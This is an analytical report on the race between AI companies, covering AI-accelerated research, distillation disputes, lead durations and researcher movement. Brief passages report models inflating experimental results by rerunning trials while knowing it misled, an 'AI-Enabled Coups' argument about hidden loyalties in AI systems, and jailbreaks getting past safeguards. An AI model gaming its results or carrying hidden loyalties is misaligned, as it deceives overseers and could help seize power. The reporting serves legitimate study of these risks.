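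The prospect of such a lead also changes how much trust a company needs in its rival before it will hold back. In the extended version of the philosophy teacher's model, a company that stood to lose only a market needed less trust than a state did, but it would need as much as a state if it expected the winner to rule over it.

The fear affects how companies do research as well as how fast they do it. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* holds that everyone serious about winning the race is trying to automate AI research, and that until they succeed, other uses of AI serve mainly to raise money. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that companies that expect a decisive advantage from automating first have a strong incentive to take people out of the process. Researchers who check each result before the next experiment begins make the work safer but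 slower, so a company that keeps them has to worry that a rival without them will get ahead.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence that a lead might compound comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

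Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

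To double the overall pace of progress, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both methods and the amount of computing used in training, so if that computing grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the amount of computing stays the same, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold speed-up needs nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because the easier ideas are gone. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

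METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem by measuring what people achieved. In this small pilot, people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. However, unlike much research, the task had a single number to improve.

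METR also examined OpenAI's measurements of 13 models the company had trained since 2022, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. One would expect an acceleration like this if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

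We would also expect this if OpenAI had neglected pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. That would produce a single burst of progress, whereas progress from recursive self-improvement would have to keep accelerating. A few months of data aren't enough to tell which happened.

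The measure also has weaknesses. Kaplan notes that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its products improved a great deal. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this difference, which is that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

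The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), raised a similar doubt about Anthropic. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through a problem before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, through the same improvement, and Anthropic only made it later. The coding agents that people credit for Anthropic's speed-up were not good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's. OpenAI moved ahead of its rivals after its speed-up, but Anthropic later caught up, so that lead did not compound.

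### What AI still can't do

The first step of the argument requires AI to do research without people, not just to speed up research that still depends on them. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, tested whether AI can do this by asking Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

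Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, but 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably learned about the human technique in training still failed to match it.

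Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though it is improving exceptionally fast. They tested only one technique, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies and warned that most tests of AI's research ability use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR's finding at Anthropic also concerned well-specified tasks. The results are compatible if AI has become very good at running experiments but is still poor at deciding which are worth doing and whether they worked. For now, every company needs people for those decisions. The misleading write-ups also suggest that a company that removed its human checkers too early might overestimate its lead.

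### Models that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders may not know how large a company's lead is, because companies use new models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. METR dated Anthropic's progress by when most employees gained access to each model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic had made one jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. OpenAI's loss measurements also include an unreleased model that is well ahead of its best public one.

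Outsiders may not learn of such progress for several months. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version added that exceeding a factor of two was plausible. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public therefore learned of this possibility nearly four months late. If progress were as fast as in the table above, the leader could pull far ahead in that time.

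Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". States have the same problem when they negotiate inspections, because an inspector who can confirm that a weapon exists may also learn how to build it. METR's visit eased the problem because METR could publish its overall judgment without the details. But Anthropic chose to invite METR, and rivals have to trust METR's conclusion.

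### Chips, experiments and slow factories

Even AI that could do all the research might not produce a runaway lead. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better models must supply more research labour, the extra labour must increase the total research effort despite limited computing, and that effort must produce still better models. Evidence from Anthropic greatly strengthened Davidson's confidence in the first link but did much less for the second. Anthropic's training computing did not grow faster during the speed-up, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra chips. But limited computing could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Some improvements may also appear only in much larger models, which no amount of research would make affordable.

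If companies faced a cap, the gap between them would become larger than it is today but would then stop growing, and the follower would know that it could reach the cap too. Its reason to fear the leader would depend on what the leader could do before the follower caught up.

The leader might not be able to do much with its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports several reasons why. Political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. New weapons also require procurement, production and training, which take years however good the design is. These objections are strongest for military hardware. A company could use a better hacking system immediately, without building a factory, although using it against rivals would be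 a crime.

### Why a company would need its government

A frontier model runs in large data centres that cannot be moved or hidden. Its owner needs electricity, chips and staff, all within reach of the police. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would not leave superintelligence to a start-up, which he compared to developing the atomic bomb by "letting Uber just improvise". Anthropic's position is even weaker because it rents much of its computing from Google and Amazon, which could cut off that computing if Anthropic tried to subdue them.

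A government that has the power to stop a company may not use it in time. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and that most of what the public knows about the risks comes from those companies. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A government that learned of a breakthrough months afterwards might already depend on the company, for instance to defend its own networks.

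The leading company would need protection as well as permission. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival state would have reason to attack the data centres before anyone finished building it. A company has no army to deter such an attack. Only its government could defend it, and would presumably want control of the technology in return.

A company is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage over other companies without also becoming a problem for its own state. Its rivals can therefore turn to a government that has its own reasons to fear the leading company. This is the clearest difference from the security dilemma Jervis described, in which a state that fears a rival's new weapon has no higher authority to ask for help.

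### Whether a company could take power from a state

That protection would fail if the company could overpower the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group might be able to do so. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and they fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove that obstacle. A president or a general might lead the group, but leaders of an AI company would have two advantages. They could keep the most capable systems for themselves and build hidden loyalties into systems they sold to the army. The argument assumes that AI can replace a large share of the people who run a country, and that nobody discovers the hidden loyalties in time.

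Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the wider assumption that capability leads quickly to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and stress that people decide how much authority to give a system. An army that tested its software, bought from several suppliers and kept people in command would be hard to take over from within. But competition could weaken these precautions. Generals who feared that China was automating faster might accept a system they did not understand.

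Companies have conquered states before. The English East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and later governed much of India with a private army larger than Britain's own. But it took power from weaker states far from home. It bought influence in Parliament but never replaced it, and Parliament ended the company's rule in 1858. An AI company that hoped to do better would have to defeat its own government, whose courts enforce its contracts and whose laws give its shares their value.

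The leading company might do even better by becoming its government's partner. Katzke and Futerman expect that whoever controlled a national superintelligence project would gain more power at home than democratic checks could contain. If a company ran the project, the law would still formally protect its rivals, but the officials enforcing it might depend on that company for their security. A rival that expected this would have reason to compete for the government's favour as well as to build better models.

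## DeepSeek, copying and falling prices: how long a lead lasts

So far, leads in AI have tended to disappear rather than grow. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no model since has led for as long. The best-known case of a follower catching up is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025.

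### What DeepSeek did, and what it cost

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well in mathematics and programming as the finished o1. DeepSeek started with V3, an ordinary language model it had released in December, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. The model tried each problem many times, and training strengthened the reasoning that led to correct answers. DeepSeek published its method and made R1 open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and alter its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It charged about $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

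A week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors had heard that DeepSeek's training cost less than $6 million, and feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips.

That figure covered only V3's final training run, priced as if the chips were rented. It left out staff, earlier experiments, failed attempts and the stage that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said had cost about $294,000. Within days, Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many.

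Amodei also argued that V3 was roughly as cheap as people should have expected. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, and he thought it was still the better model. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also perhaps a factor of two less advanced than year-old American models, so it could have cost an eighth as much and still fit the trend. He concluded that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models 7–10 months older for a good deal less money. Amodei runs a competitor, and readers couldn't check what Sonnet cost, but DeepSeek also stated in its own paper that its figure left out earlier research.

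One of his two predictions was that cheaper training would lead companies to spend more, because each would put its savings into a better model. He was right. Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion that July, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Amodei also predicted that followers would soon find it harder to keep up. Training models to reason was so new in January 2025 that a company could make huge gains by spending $1 million instead of $100,000, and he expected this to end as budgets grew. But in July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which came third in one widely used ranking, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot acknowledged in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that K3 still trailed those two.

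### How distillation works

American companies say their Chinese rivals kept up partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply.

1. A company collects many tasks that call for the ability it wants, such as finding faults in software.
2. It gives the tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
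3. It throws out bad answers, sometimes using the teacher to grade them.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers to similar tasks.

The student model learns from worked solutions instead of long trial and error, which saves time and computing power. The company doing the copying doesn't need the teacher model's weights or training data.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Along with R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models, made by training existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. The dispute is over copying a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic forbids this and does not sell Claude in China, and it accuses Chinese companies of using fake accounts and resellers to get access to the model.

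### The accusations and the answers

DeepSeek was the first company suspected of copying. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in 2024 that people apparently linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. When R1 appeared, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models but acknowledged that it had trained V3 on web pages, some of which contained answers generated by those models.

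Anthropic has given the most detailed figures, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The table shows how many exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, Anthropic attributed to each company. The periods differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
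|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | More than 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | No new count |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Not accused | More than 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | More than 400,000 in 20 days |

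In September Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. It had first accused Alibaba in June, in a letter to US senators. The letter described 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September OpenAI had accused Moonshot of widespread distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Earlier that month, three American security agencies had named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot.

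DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusation when TechInformed reported it. Alibaba did not answer questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

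China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the Americans had no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies. That argument is weak, because copying can be very quick. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

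It is harder to say how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagrees in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, concluding that distillation contributed at most a little to K3. Moonshot redesigned parts of the model and reported that these changes, along with better training methods and data, made it about 2.5 times as efficient to train as an earlier model, Kimi K2. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Kimi K2.5, which came between the two, sometimes called itself Claude, so Moonshot may well have used some of Claude's outputs. Both sides could be partly right, because a company that copies abilities from another model still has to build a model capable of learning them.

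ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to have developed its models without copying. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that its founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower. New safeguards against distillation may provide a better test of how much copying matters. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90–99% less data. If other American companies do the same and Chinese models then fall further behind, copying probably mattered a great deal.

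### Prices and months

Even without copying, a company that stops improving its model will soon have to cut its price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and, according to Amodei, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3 to 1,000, depending on the test and the level of performance.

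The lag also depends on what one measures. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also reported that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are longer, at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

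Public tests may make followers look closer than they are, because companies can prepare a model, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* put open models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, so DeepSeek's success was a poor guide to how close followers usually are.

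### What a short lead does to incentives

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues that governments should not give up safety rules for a technological lead that will vanish within months. The same reasoning could apply to a company, but a short lead affects a company's incentives in more than one way.

Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to develop and earns an extra $1 billion a month until rivals match it. The company is considering a two-month delay for more safety tests, and its rivals will not wait.

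| Rivals match the model after | Profit without the delay | Profit with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $19 billion | $17 billion |
| 6 months | $1 billion | A loss of $1 billion |

The delay costs $2 billion in both cases. With a six-month lead, being first is worth only $6 billion, so the company has much less reason to join the race. Once it has spent the $5 billion, though, it has hardly any time to earn the money back, whereas a company with a long lead could easily afford the tests.

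A smaller prize should make it easier for both sides to hold back. In the philosophy teacher's model, with a disaster nine times as bad as winning was good, building alone stopped being worthwhile when the risk of disaster reached 10%. If quick imitation halved both the value of winning and the harm of losing, that threshold would fall to about 5%. At a 20% risk, each side would need to be only 22% confident that the other would hold back, instead of 44%, to hold back itself. But in Gan's model, when the prize is small, laboratories are more likely to speed up if a rival slows down, so one company's restraint could achieve less.

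The effect of a pause depends on how much the followers copy. If a company that was six months ahead stopped for a year and its rivals kept up their pace, it would end up six months behind. But followers that relied on copying would run out of new abilities to copy and slow down too. A joint pause by the American leaders would therefore also hold back their Chinese competitors if Anthropic is right about distillation, whereas those competitors would probably overtake them if Lambert is right.

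Cheap imitation could also slow the whole race. In Interconnects, Lambert explains that strong open-weight models reduce what leaders can charge, which leaves them less profit to reinvest and makes investors less willing to fund them. But Epoch AI points out that a company unable to keep its advantage with its current model must keep building better ones. So far the pressure to build better models seems to have been stronger, since Anthropic's spending on computing has risen about fourfold a year.

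Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that companies in a close race will release models faster and with fewer precautions. It holds that the United States could secure a lead of 12–24 months over China by restricting chips and distillation. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the warning about precautions, because the leader in it cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. But even a two-year American lead over China would not put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, so American companies would still have reason to hurry.

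### Copies without the safeguards

A follower can reproduce an ability without the leader's precautions. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests and uses other systems to block dangerous ones, but says these safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from Claude. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Users of an open-weight model can also remove any safeguards it has.

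Safeguards can make copying harder, but only if other companies have them too. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil cyber abilities from Claude Fable while preparing a model called GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards hindered this, so Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protections. A careful company may therefore lose its lead because a competitor is less careful.

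Even a short lead can benefit the public if the leader uses it for defence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities by itself, but did not release it to the public. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. By the end of September, when defenders had had about half a year to prepare, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking.

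### Bombs, battleships and downloads

States have also found it hard to keep new weapons to themselves. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made Britain's own large fleet outdated, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, using a design its spies had obtained from the American project. Even with the design, the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and factories that produced plutonium.

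Chips play a similar role in AI, but only partly. A company needs a great many to train a leading model or serve millions of customers. But someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to train it, and can run a small one on a home computer. Epoch found that the best models that run on a single consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the leading models. Criminals and small groups can use a copied model, whereas bomb designs are mainly useful to states with large nuclear programmes.

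AI companies also have to sell access to the models they are trying to protect. A state can pay for its best weapons with taxes and keep them locked away, but an AI company earns back its costs by letting millions of strangers use its models, and some of those users may work for its competitors.

Catching up also has different effects for states and companies. Once the Soviet Union had its own bombs, it could begin to deter an American attack, so matching its rival made it safer. A company that matches a rival's model wins customers, but the rival can still release a better one the next month.

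### What followers cannot copy

Followers have not caught up in computing capacity. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Companies need this capacity to serve customers as well as to train models. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after releasing K3.

Many customers also stay with the leaders. Anthropic said in May that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than the best closed ones. Its revenue still grew quickly in the third quarter, after K3 appeared in July. Companies often pay for reliability, security and tools that fit their existing systems, so they may not switch to a cheaper model with similar test scores.

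Leaders also have better access to data. Lambert puts Anthropic's data budget in the billions of dollars and describes China's training-data industry as far behind. But money does not guarantee a lead. In July, Lambert ranked Moonshot's K3 above the best models from Google and Meta, although both companies had far more money.

Unreleased models may be the hardest advantage to copy. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which the general public cannot use. Tech Jacks Solutions notes in a summary of Epoch's work that models like this may make the true lag longer than four months. A company that fears copying has a reason to release its best models later, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such delays can make pacing impossible to sustain.

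## Researchers who change employers and found rival companies

Keeping a model unreleased does not stop the researchers who know how to build it from joining a competitor or starting one. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, mapped the connections of about 60 leading figures to some 40 organisations and found a small, dense network with OpenAI at its centre. Researchers' moves between AI companies could make the companies less afraid of one another, since each employs people who know the others well, but researchers who left to start their own companies also created some of the rivals that are now racing.

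### How Anthropic began

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, and nearly a dozen colleagues. Among them were Tom Brown, lead author on OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, whose work on scaling laws showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. OpenAI wished Amodei "and his co-founders all the best" in an announcement quoted by Longterm Wiki. Their new company, Anthropic, raised $124 million in its first funding round, according to the EA Forum. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion of revenue in a single quarter.

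Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that Amodei left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. A 2026 Wall Street Journal account, republished by To Vima, also describes struggles over power and credit. Amodei kept Greg Brockman away from the language-model project and felt that Sam Altman gave him too little recognition. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board. He also wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that work on safety for the public good, and said the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

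The dispute over safety is hard to separate from the personal one, because someone who doubts a leader's word will also doubt that leader's promises about safety. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that there was no point arguing with people whose vision you don't share and whom you don't trust. Instead, he said, "you go off and do your thing, they go off and do their thing" (Business Today, 2026).

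The split turned one frontier company into two. Musk added another when he started xAI with researchers who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI had hired many of its early researchers from Google. Three of the five American frontier companies began with people who did not trust an existing company with AI. If more competitors make a race more dangerous, as the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imply, people who leave over safety and found a rival may increase the risk they wanted to reduce.

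Fletcher and Khan conclude that Anthropic sped up the product race its founders had hoped to moderate. The best evidence comes from 2022. Anthropic had an early version of Claude that summer and, by its own account, held it back partly to avoid setting off a race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* the following year that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic reached OpenAI, whose leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. OpenAI had the technology ready when it launched ChatGPT, and might have released it soon anyway. Still, few episodes in the industry look more like a security dilemma, because OpenAI heard what Anthropic could do but not that Anthropic meant to wait.

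### The later spinoffs

OpenAI lost more of its leaders after November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and reinstated him five days later. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. The company therefore doesn't have to please customers, but its rivals also have no products from which to judge its progress.

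Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left the same year and founded Thinking Machines Lab. By February 2025 it had about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI, according to Contrary Research. One was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had gone to Anthropic in August 2024 and stayed about five months. Safety researchers don't always leave because of a quarrel. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Schulman as saying that he left OpenAI to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to it.

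Other leading researchers have moved as often:

| Researcher | Employers, in order |
|---|---|
| John Schulman | OpenAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines |
| Barret Zoph | Google, OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI |
| Noam Shazeer | Google, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI, DeepMind, xAI |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up by hiring. It paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence group. Scale's other customers began to cut ties with it. Meta reportedly offered recruits packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and sometimes more, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Meta also hired Daniel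 Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. But several of its prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

Recruitment can weaken a new competitor as well as create one. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Zoph and two other members of Thinking Machines' founding team. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money, and suggested that OpenAI had also seen a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising. In July Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said the workload was more than her health could sustain, and a day later OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining the company to work on recursive self-improvement (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*).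 Two weeks earlier, Thinking Machines had released a large open-weight model that it had trained from scratch (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026, *Inkling*).

No spinoff founded after xAI has joined the leading companies, and starting one has become more expensive. New laboratories struggle to match the pay at established companies and to get enough chips. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with several senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company intended to speed up science with AI. By December it had hired 43 people and raised $1.2 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That sum is nearly ten times what Anthropic raised in its first round.

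Some people who leave over safety neither join nor found a competitor. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Such departures still leave fewer cautious people inside. Fletcher and Khan see a pattern in which OpenAI's safety researchers go to Anthropic or to new ventures while its more commercial staff stay or come back. OpenAI can hire replacements, as it did when Leike arrived to lead alignment work around the time Amodei left. But Leike also moved to Anthropic in 2024, saying that safety at OpenAI had not kept up with its products.

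### Who moves where

The most detailed recent figures come from the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 60% of those who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%). In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

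These ratios partly measure growth, since a company that doubles in size hires far more people than it loses even if many of its staff want to leave. Retention figures from the investment firm SignalFire, reported by Fortune (2025), are a better guide to loyalty. In 2025, Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

AI workers were already changing employers often before ChatGPT. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, studied moves between companies from 2010 to 2022 in a database of about 535 million employment records. The top tenth of companies hired 73% of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Yet the companies most central to these moves changed more often than in other kinds of work. In the United States,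 72.6% of them kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other workers. The data show that companies can lose their lead in AI hiring, but they include banks, shops and car makers, so they don't show that the leading AI developers can be overtaken.

### What researchers take with them

In Jervis's account of the security dilemma, states can count each other's ships but have to guess at each other's intentions. An AI company that has hired dozens of people from a rival has less to guess about, because these employees can describe how the rival's managers talk about risk and whether its safety tests ever delay a product. This should reduce the uncertainty that a security dilemma depends on.

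Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers. Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers, a technique that goes back to a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Two of its authors, Amodei and Leike, now work at Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan note that the scaling laws Kaplan worked out at OpenAI became the foundation of Anthropic's strategy. Safety methods have spread in the same way. Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, a co-founder who studies what happens inside neural networks, and later led a similar team at DeepMind. Even a researcher who gives away no secrets remembers which ideas failed, and can save a new employer months of work. The companies therefore understand each other better and remain more closely matched.

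The reassurance has limits. Anthropic hires many people from DeepMind and loses few of its own, so it probably knows more about its rivals than they know about it. The knowledge also goes out of date, so someone who left six months ago can't say whether their old employer is now keeping a promise to slow down, which is what the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would need to know.

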